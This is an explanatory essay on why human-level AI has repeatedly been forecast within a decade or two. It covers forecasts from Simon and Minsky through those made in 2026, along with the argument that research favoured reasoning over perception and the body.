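# Why human-level AI has so often been forecast within a decade or two, and the argument that research on reasoning neglected perception and the body

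## What human-level AI means and why researchers began with reasoning

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do what people need intelligence to do. From its beginnings in the 1950s, many of its researchers wanted to build human-level AI, a machine able to do roughly the full range of what people can do, and not only programs for single jobs. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted such a machine within twenty years. Other founders soon predicted one within ten years, fifteen years or a generation, and all of those dates passed without one.

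Over the same decades computers proved theorems, beat the world chess champion and then beat the best players of Go, all of them things that people had long regarded as the height of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traced the missed dates partly to a mistaken sense of what is hard. Complex mathematics and board games turned out to be relatively easy for machines. The trouble lay in what people do without much thought, such as making sense of a scene or walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. (Her list also included carrying on a conversation, an item that has aged badly since chatbots became good at it.)

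AI succeeded at a series of tasks that looked hard, while forecasts of human-level AI repeatedly failed. One explanation is that researchers worked on reasoning, did well at it, and concluded that they had done much of the work, when most of the difficulty lay in perception and bodily skill. Whether that explanation holds depends a good deal on what "human-level" means.

### What counts as human-level

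Definitions of human-level AI differ on whether physical work counts. A machine that keeps a restaurant's accounts, plans its menu and handles complaints by telephone might satisfy one definition, while another would also require it to carry plates through a busy room. Simon's forecast fits the more demanding definition, since he spoke of "any work that a man can do".

Recent definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), now the more common name for human-level AI, tend to leave out physical tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that the word "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion.

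*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact version, under which a machine must match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of ability from a theory that psychologists built on a century of human test results, and gives each a tenth of the total score. Two of the ten are seeing and hearing, so the score covers much of perception. It leaves out touch and motor skill because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement). The nearest thing to a physical test is the speed of moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse. A machine could therefore score 100% without being able to butter a slice of bread. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which proposes a different way of scoring the same abilities, accepts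 that a system could reach 95% and still lack motor control or the ability to find its way around the real world.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts through robots and other machines, uses "physical AGI" for the wider goal of a system that combines broad understanding and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, at a level comparable to capable people. Hendrycks's machine could arrive decades before this one, so it makes no sense to score forecasts of the two against the same event.

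Reasoning here means drawing a conclusion from information already in hand, as when a traveller uses a timetable to work out which train will arrive before noon. Perception comes before reasoning and turns raw input from senses or sensors into usable information about the world. Someone who recognises a sister's voice on a bad telephone line is perceiving, and would find it hard to say how. A sensorimotor skill couples perception to movement, such as tightening a hand on a wet glass as it begins to slip. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Even a machine as simple as a robot vacuum cleaner has one, but a chess program on a server does not.

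Symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s, programs intelligence as rules operating on explicit symbols. Given the statements that Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cleo, and a rule about grandparents, such a program will conclude that Ann is Cleo's grandparent without any information about what Ann looks like. In 1976 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell turned the approach into a general thesis, the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a system of this sort has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". As Mitchell explains, the hypothesis implies that a digital computer could be generally intelligent without copying any non-symbolic process of the brain or body.

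### Why reasoning came first

The choice to begin with reasoning is older than the name "artificial intelligence", and at first it had a practical motive. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing considered how to build a machine that imitated a whole person. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) recounts in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Turing thought the brain might well be too large to fit inside the moving, sensing body and would have to control it remotely. The sensors and motors of the day also might not be good enough. Turing concluded that the best places to start were games and cryptography and, to a lesser extent, translation and mathematics.

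Two years later Turing was less sure about the order. One could begin with something very abstract, like chess. Or one could give a machine the best sense organs that money could buy and teach it English as adults teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought that researchers should try both. He also guessed that the brain spends most of its storage on visual impressions and only a very small fraction on the higher kinds of thinking. Yet he did not regard eyes or legs as essential to a machine's education, and pointed to Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as evidence that a pupil can learn as long as teacher and pupil have some way of communicating. (Keller did have touch and a body, so her case shows only that a mind can do without particular senses.)

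The equipment remained poor for a long time. According to Brooks, someone who wanted to work on computer vision in the early 1960s had to take a photograph on film, make a print and fix it to a drum. The drum turned and moved up and down beside a single light sensor until the computer had an array of brightness values. By the late 1970s a camera could feed a digital image straight into a computer, but this took twenty or thirty pounds of apparatus that cost tens of thousands of dollars. A chess move, by contrast, could be typed on a keyboard and printed out. Researchers therefore worked on problems the machines could handle, which were games, symbolic calculus, proofs in logic, and arithmetic problems typed in English.

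Besides the practical motive, researchers had a theory of what intelligence is. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon set it out in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which gave the field its name and was written to raise $13,500 for a two-month summer meeting of ten researchers. They started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. This doesn't exclude seeing or walking, but in practice it favours abilities that people can already describe. A chess player can state the rules and give reasons for a move, while almost nobody can explain how they tell one face from another.

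McCarthy and colleagues also suggested that much of human thinking consists of manipulating words according to rules. They allowed that computers might be too small and slow for many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was programming. This was a bold view in 1955. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) notes that the IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory. Anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine was assuming, perhaps without noticing, that most of what the brain does is unnecessary. Armstrong and colleagues think this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right at the time.

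The founders did consider the senses. Each of the four attached a statement of what he meant to work on, and their plans differed. McCarthy argued that trial and error applied directly to the link between sensory data and movement would never produce very complicated behaviour, so a machine should do its trial and error at a more abstract level, with the help of something like a language. Minsky wanted a machine that formed abstractions of what it sensed and matching abstractions of what its movements did. By pairing them, it could predict the result of a movement and try out solutions in an internal model of its surroundings before it acted. Shannon observed that people who discuss mechanical intelligence usually think of proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He proposed to begin instead with simple environments and work up by easy stages, though these environments were to be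 mathematical, not physical. Minsky and Shannon thus had plans that a later critic of symbolic AI might have liked, so the charge that the field neglected perception and the body has to rest on what it did afterwards.

By the following summer, researchers had a working program that reasoned. *The Logic Theory Machine* (Newell and Simon, 1956) described the program, usually known as the Logic Theorist, which found proofs in elementary logic, the logic of "not", "or" and "if … then". It kept a list of axioms and of theorems already proved, and it worked backwards from the formula it had to prove. It first looked for a known theorem that would turn into the target when other expressions replaced the variables. If that failed, it looked for a known theorem of the form "if A, then the target" and made A the new target. If the target itself had the form "if A, then C", the program could also find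 a known "if A, then B" and set out to prove "if B, then C". The proof was complete when one of these chains reached an axiom or theorem on the list.

For example, suppose the target is "if p implies not-p, then not-p". One of the axioms is "if A or A, then A". Replacing A with not-p gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". In this logic, "p implies not-p" is defined as "not-p or not-p", so the proof is complete. Longer proofs have too many possible steps to try them all in a reasonable time, so the program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which theorems to try.

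Proving theorems suited the computers of 1956 very well, because the program received everything it needed as formulas and anyone could check the proof line by line. A robot that has to clear a table has neither advantage, but researchers found a way to state its problems formally too. In 1963 Larry Roberts showed at MIT that a computer could recover the edges of flat-sided wooden blocks from a carefully lit scene. According to Brooks, this persuaded others that perception was solvable in principle, and that they could fairly give a program a ready-made description of where the blocks were. A simulated world of this kind, called the "blocks world", then served as the main test bed of AI for decades.

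Brooks insists that nobody worked on blocks for their own sake; people wanted general intelligence and used the tools they had. That explains well how the field started, but it does less to explain Simon's remark, quoted by Mitchell, that "everything of interest in cognition happens above the 100-millisecond level". Recognising one's mother takes about a tenth of a second, so someone who believes Simon will not study perception even when good cameras are available.

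### Three claims inside one critique

The complaint that AI research neglected perception and the body contains three separate claims. The difficulty claim is that perception and action make up most of the difficulty of building human-level AI. If so, a household robot would have far more trouble finding and lifting a mug than working out that it belongs in the cupboard. The dependence claim is that human-like reasoning cannot exist without perception, action or a body. On this view, a machine that had never lifted or dropped anything could not think about weight as a person does, however much it had read. The priority claim is that research should begin with perception and action and add reasoning later. A laboratory would then build a machine that can cross a cluttered room before one that can plan a journey.

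Writers often conflate the difficulty claim with the dependence claim. They usually attribute the difficulty claim to the roboticist Hans Moravec, citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that adult-level reasoning tasks have been easier to program than a small child's perception and movement. But in the passage that Mitchell quotes, Moravec also makes the dependence claim, that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it.

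Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose capable robots need eighty more years of work, machine reasoning needs only ten, and reasoning doesn't require senses. Then the difficulty claim is true and the dependence claim is false. The priority claim may well be false too, since it would make sense to build the reasoning machine first and use it to help develop the robots.

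Or suppose that nothing can reason like a person without some experience of handling objects, but that a cheap camera and a simple arm provide enough of it, and reasoning takes much longer to build. Then the dependence claim is true and the difficulty claim is false. The priority claim doesn't follow from the dependence claim either, just as the builders of an aeroplane can design the wings before the engine even though it can't fly without one.

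The claim that research should begin with perception and movement could be true even if they are the smaller part of the problem and reasoning is possible without them. For example, a laboratory might do best to begin there because warehouses will pay for a robot that lifts boxes, and that income can fund the rest of its work.

Each claim needs different evidence. One can assess the difficulty claim by comparing how fast machines have improved at seeing, moving and reasoning, and how much work each took. A single machine that reasoned as people do without ever having had senses or a body would refute the dependence claim, however slow progress in robotics had been. To assess the priority claim, one must compare research programmes that started with reasoning with those that started with perception and the body.

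The claim about difficulty also depends on how the goal is defined. Simon's machine has to do any work a person can do, so being unable to handle a mug counts against it. The definition that Hendrycks and colleagues give does not require handling objects, and it includes little more than seeing and hearing from the abilities the critics had in mind. Perception and action could therefore make up most of the difficulty of Simon's goal but only a modest part of theirs.

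## What was forecast, from 1957 to 2026

### Dated forecasts, 1957 to 1970

The most famous early forecasts come from a speech Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text, which they had worked out together, as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. It predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics took seriously. It also predicted that within the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon based these predictions on recent developments and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", according to an old mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*.

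None of the four is a forecast of human-level AI, since a program can win at chess and do nothing else. The speech did contain such a forecast, but without a date. Simon said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in the original for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finds it unclear what Simon meant by this. He thinks Simon probably expected highly general machines within a few decades, given the ten-year dates for chess and music. Citing the speech as a forecast of human-level AI by 1967 wrongly attaches the ten-year date to the undated forecast.

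The chess prediction did not come true on time. In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that tracks AI forecasts, and Deep Blue, an IBM machine, did not beat the human champion until 1997. In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

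In 1960 Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be technically capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People who quote this line usually leave out what follows, where Simon asks which jobs people would still hold in 1980. He answered with comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party does the work at which it is relatively best. Suppose a machine keeps a firm's books at a tenth of a clerk's cost and shifts rubble at nine-tenths of a labourer's cost. The machine is cheaper at both, but as long as machines are scarce, the firm gains more by using them for the books and leaving the rubble to people.

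Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in "flexible manipulation of those parts of the environment that are relatively rough". He had in mind some manual work and the control of machines such as earth-movers. He also listed face-to-face services and some kinds of problem-solving that can't be reduced to a routine.

Because of this passage, Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI at all. That doesn't quite follow. Even if machines were better than people at every job, people would still have a comparative advantage where the machines' lead was smallest, so the passage is compatible with a machine that can do everything. Simon's sentence about capability is therefore still a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, including physical work, and it was wrong. But the passage does show that he had considered the body, because he put rough physical work among the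 tasks at which machines would do relatively worst. That is a step towards the difficulty claim, though he assumed that twenty years would be enough for physical work too.

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave more dates than anyone else in this period. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. His guess assumed that it would happen within the next century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he named 1978 as the date of an "explosive development in science", after machines had begun to design better machines. He estimated the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

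Three years later Good introduced the "ultraintelligent machine", which "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more likely than not to be built before 2000. By 1970 his predicted date was 1994, give or take ten years. His time to AI, the number of years between the date of a forecast and the date it predicts, grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970, because his predicted date became 16 years later over those eight years.

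Minsky was vaguer. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". In 1967 he pointed to programs that played games, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary language. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This was a forecast about intellect, not the ability to do any job, so a machine without hands could have fulfilled it. It is much easier to defend in 2026, after AI has solved several famous mathematical problems, than it was in the 1990s, when the generation he had allowed came to an end.

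McCarthy's forecast is known only second-hand. Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy, when he started Stanford's AI project in 1963, meant to have "a fully intelligent machine" within ten years, and that this had seemed plausible at the time. Muehlhauser found no such statement by McCarthy from the 1960s. He did find a 2006 remark in which McCarthy said the Dartmouth meeting had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". That remark is consistent with Moravec's report but doesn't confirm the ten years.

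| Who and when | What they forecast | By when | Grounds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer as world chess champion, and three other goals | 1967 | Recent programs and the speed of research | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Machines that handle the whole range of problems people have worked on | "A visible future" | The same | No date to check |
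| Good, 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989 | A personal guess | Missed |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines technically capable of any human work | 1980 | His view of what automation could technically do | Missed |
| Minsky, 1961 | Machines that may surpass people in general intelligence | "Our lifetime" | Work on machines that solve intellectual problems | Had not happened when Minsky died in 2016 |
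| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 | A comparison with animal and infant intelligence | Missed |
| McCarthy, 1963, as Moravec reported in 1988 | A fully intelligent machine | 1973 | None on record | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by 2000 | Expected machines to help design their successors | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Programs for games, mathematics and language | Missed |
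| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | A revision of his earlier dates | Missed |

These forecasts came from a few prominent people. Most early publications in AI contain no such forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one down. Some of his sources were openly cautious. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He proposed that people and computers work together in the meantime, and added that the fifteen years he had allowed for this "may be 10 or 500".

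In a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to talk John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, out of his doubts. McCarthy told Pierce that his view of computers was static and partly obsolete. Minsky thought it possible, though unlikely, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory "could be as intelligent as man in fairly broad areas." (A smartphone of 2015 was 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704.) He also offered to bet that the same machine could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, called these "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

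Shannon sat on the same panel, and his views were closer to Pierce's than to those of his Dartmouth colleagues. He said computers could easily do long calculations but were poor at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He thought these might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. In 1963 he wrote that the question of what to do about machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future". So a forecaster of the time could have found a more sober view within the field.

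### The disputed quotation in *Life*

The table leaves out one of the best-known forecasts because Minsky, who supposedly made it, denied it. On 20 November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford. Darrach reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine as generally intelligent as the average person would exist in "from three to eight years". It would handle Shakespeare, office politics and car maintenance, and then educate itself: "In a few months it will be at genius level". Darrach wrote that he had checked the forecast with other researchers, and that many thought fifteen years more realistic.

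Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that Minsky protested when the article came out. McCorduck mentions a long rebuttal, and Crevier mentions a letter. Muehlhauser found no copy and ends his study by asking whether anyone has one. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael's group was changing computers during the visit and never showed him anything. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Turing "Ronald". Darrach also claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier, it could barely get down a straight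 corridor.

Minsky's account of what he believed in 1970 is harder to check. In the 1997 interview he said he had shared McCarthy's "realism", the view that with hard work an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest source Muehlhauser could find for this view dates from 1981 for Minsky and 1977 for McCarthy. In 1977 McCarthy said the field needed conceptual breakthroughs: "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". He expected it to take "five to 500 years". A year later a reporter wrote that he gave the same range for domestic robots, a different target. Both men may have held these views in 1970 or come to them after a decade of disappointment.

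Minsky's 1967 book shows that he was an optimist, but the generation he allowed there is much longer than the eight years in *Life*. The *Life* quotation should not count as his forecast. The fifteen-year forecast that Darrach attributed to other researchers is no more reliable, since it rests on the same reporter's word. For someone who doesn't know, a range like McCarthy's is a more honest answer than a single date, but his forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong because its five hundred years end in 2477.

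### Why dates became rare after 1973

The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992, though he found several forecasts in his reading that the collection had missed. But according to the histories he read, most researchers had understood by the early to mid-1970s how hard human-level AI was likely to be.

They had several reasons. An advisory committee reported in 1966 that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was about to, and the US government stopped paying for machine translation. In 1973 the British government used a critical report by James Lighthill to justify ending its support for AI research at all but two universities. The American defence research agency DARPA also cut its AI funding around that time. Funding cuts do not explain everything, though, since the historian and AI researcher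 Nils Nilsson counts the years from about 1975 to 1985 as boom times.

The programs had also disappointed. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered MIT's AI laboratory being in "explosive growth" when he visited in 1974. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems. According to Nilsson, the field turned in the 1970s from general problem-solvers to programs for particular kinds of expertise, partly because building general intelligent systems was "very hard". Researchers who had seen the first predicted dates pass also became wary of naming new ones. A 1972 survey still found some who expected human-level AI within twenty years, so the change was mainly in what they said publicly.

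When enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, it was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow kind of problem. They could be useful without being able to do anything else. The first commercial success, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The chemical firm DuPont had a hundred expert systems in use and five hundred in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

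The talk at the time was sometimes grander than that. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for "intelligent computers". A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by asking whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough to genuine intelligence, but later described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work and predicted many more years of effort before computer thought rose "above the idiot level". Muehlhauser reads the opening as a journalist's hook, and the rest of the article supports his reading.

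Senior researchers also warned against their own field's publicity. Minsky and Roger Schank, another AI researcher, argued in 1984 that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. That year Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by describing "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that inflated expectations would end in disaster, which McDermott called an "AI Winter". The phrase, now common for any slump in AI, was first used as a warning during a boom. The failure of the expert-systems market is poor evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, since few people had made any.

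### Dates from computer hardware

Moravec made two of the three forecasts from the quiet years, and the AI scientist David Waltz made the third. All three came from projecting the growth of computer power to the point where a machine would match an estimate of the brain's, and none was based on expert systems.

The method uses three numbers: the computing power of a brain (B), the computing power of an affordable machine today (C), and the number of years in which such machines double in power (d). Affordable machines are then forecast to match the brain's computing power in d × log₂(B/C) years. For example, suppose a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second and an affordable machine performs 10¹⁰. The machine has to become a million times faster, which takes about twenty doublings, or about thirty years at eighteen months each.

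A forecast of this kind may shift by only a few years even if its estimate for the brain is far off. If the brain's true figure in the example is ten times higher, the machine needs only 3.3 more doublings, or five more years. Forecasters could therefore name a date again without claiming to know how the remaining research problems would be solved, and without relying on whichever programs were impressive that year.

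The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1999. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) recounts that he estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, combined this with Moore's law (the steady doubling of what fits on a chip), and arrived at human-level AI in 2029. That was thirty years away, longer than Simon or Good had allowed, and the date is still ahead. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson instead asked AI experts how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered in twenty years, and extended their answers to get a forecast of a century or more.

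Forecasting from hardware means assuming that somebody will know how to program a sufficiently powerful machine by the time it exists. Ege Erdil, a forecaster then at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and so 10²⁴ by the age of thirty, after about a billion seconds. The training of the largest AI systems passed that total around 2023, but human-level AI did not appear then. Erdil concluded in March 2025 that the missing part was a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. That much computing power was evidently not sufficient by itself, but it may still have been necessary, in which case human-level AI could not have arrived by Simon's date of 1980.

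### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

In the October 2025 podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why he expected "the decade of agents" and not the year of agents. Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI and a former head of AI at Tesla, meant AI agents that a company could employ like a staff member or an intern. He said that agents were not yet intelligent enough, could not use a computer properly and forgot what people told them. When Patel asked why this should take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy cited about fifteen years of watching how other people's predictions turned out. He said the problems looked solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me".

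When OpenAI started, Karpathy recalled, AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. People had since dropped physical tasks from the definition, which he called "a pretty major concession". He guessed that work someone could do from home makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy. His ten-year forecast therefore covers a much smaller range of work than Simon's twenty-year forecast did.

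Karpathy soon changed his mind about part of it. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports his view that coding agents crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025, two months after the interview. Programming is only part of what an employee does, so this reversal does not by itself give a new estimate to replace the decade. Wiblin (2026) describes a similar reversal among experts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* He recorded a video about why their forecasts had lengthened, and found that they were shortening again by the time he published it.

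Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He also forecast that by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a higher standard than human-level AI.

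Patel's main evidence came from mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argued that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that machines do best, because a proposed change to a training method either improves the results or does not. He also cited the evaluation group METR, which found that progress on well-defined tasks at Anthropic was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. On this argument, if AI speeds up AI research enough, the other fields will soon follow.

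Three days later Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a shorter timeline but a lower probability. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He meant systems "much better than humans at almost everything" that people could hardly compete with.

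Christiano's more widely reported figure, a risk of about 10% over the next year, refers to AI taking power from humanity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports both figures and adds that in a lecture a week earlier, Christiano had called a takeover within three years "a high risk". Like Patel, Christiano pointed to mathematics, where AI systems had produced hundreds of results in about a month.

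Erdil made a more cautious forecast in April 2025, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025). His median for the full automation of remote work was about twenty years away, with a 30% chance of its happening within ten. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home, and from this he estimated a worldwide total of roughly $20 trillion. If the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia kept growing exponentially, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years. Erdil expected the growth to slow, as it had for internet companies after 2000, so he chose a much later date.

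By November 2026 Erdil had moved to Google DeepMind, and his median forecast for "full automation" was 2040. If this includes remote work, as the phrase suggests, his date had moved at least five years earlier in nineteen months. The figure appears in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

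Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving AI when the supply of chips and real-world data hardly grows. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to justify high confidence. Kokotajlo expects AI to take over the whole research process, and thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He expects present weaknesses, such as the amount of data AI needs to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

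Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to how Kokotajlo's group uses METR's findings. The findings concern how far AI has automated AI research at one company. They do not show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon become superhuman at everything else, which may require data collected in the world. This is a fair objection to Patel's argument too. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts from the previous eighteen months had been too slow.

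The following forecasts were still open in December 2026.

| Who and when | What they forecast | By when, and how likely | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1977 | The success of AI research | 1982 to 2477 | The need for conceptual breakthroughs |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Brain estimate and Moore's law |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that can work like an employee at a computer | About 2035 | Experience of earlier predictions |
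| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | Mathematics and faster AI research |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | One in three by November 2027, if nobody slows down | Mathematics and METR's findings |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | Doubts that software can improve itself that far without more chips and data |
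| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | In 2025, trends in revenue and computing power |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same intelligence explosion | More than 50% before 2029 | AI close to automating AI research |

Simon and Minsky made flat statements, but the forecasters of 2026 mostly give probabilities, so a single outcome will be weaker evidence of whether they were right. Their targets are also less clear about whether AI must be able to do physical work. An AI could outdo the best expert in every academic field by 2030 and still be unable to unload a lorry. Erdil makes the most specific forecast about robots. He predicts that in 2027, the year in which Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, AI will be able to control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Even then, people would still be doing the rough manual work that Simon expected them to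 be doing in 1980.

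## How regular the pattern is, and how accurate forecasts have been

The forecasts of Simon, Good and Minsky are famous partly because they failed, so they are a poor guide to how often researchers predicted human-level AI ten or twenty years ahead. Measuring this requires a larger collection that includes rarely quoted forecasts. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used such a collection to test the saying that human-level AI is always about twenty years away.

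### Ninety-five forecasts

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human cognitive ability. Some forecasters named a year and others a range, and some were predicting a machine well above or slightly below human level.

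To compare the forecasts, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, so Good's "1994, give or take ten years" became 1994. If a forecaster gave the year by which the chance would reach 50%, Armstrong used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. He did not adjust dates for superintelligence or partial AI, because the collection had few of either, in roughly equal numbers.

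Phrases such as "within thirty years" were hard to interpret because they could mean a deadline of thirty years or a range with a midpoint of fifteen. Armstrong decided such cases by reading extracts from the originals. His decisions can affect how well the forecasts match the saying, because "within forty years", read as a range, becomes a forecast of twenty years, the figure in the saying.

The cynical explanation for the saying is that a date fifteen to twenty-five years ahead is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert forecasts (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. No other range was as popular, but the remaining forecasts were widely scattered. Forecasts were commonly fifty years apart,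 and seven forecasters named dates after 2100.

A rival explanation, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect human-level AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named it in 2007 after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster behind each of 55 forecasts was likely to die. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of that estimate.

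If people expected AI to arrive just before they died, older forecasters should predict much shorter waits than younger ones. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of an edited version of the collection, also found practically no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted time to AI. Some individuals may still hope that AI will save them from death, but that hope doesn't explain the general pattern.

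Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 with those still open, and found that the two groups had similar times to AI. They took this as a sign that newer forecasters were repeating old mistakes. That suspicion is reasonable, but the earlier failures alone don't show that the open forecasts are wrong. Until human-level AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, even if AI is about to arrive.

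### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded from the near-identical results for experts and non-experts that expertise contributed nothing to these forecasts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence about the future of AI, showed that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error. The public spreadsheet has no column that separates experts from non-experts, but it has one headed "expert authority" with 62 entries marked, the same number as the supposed experts.

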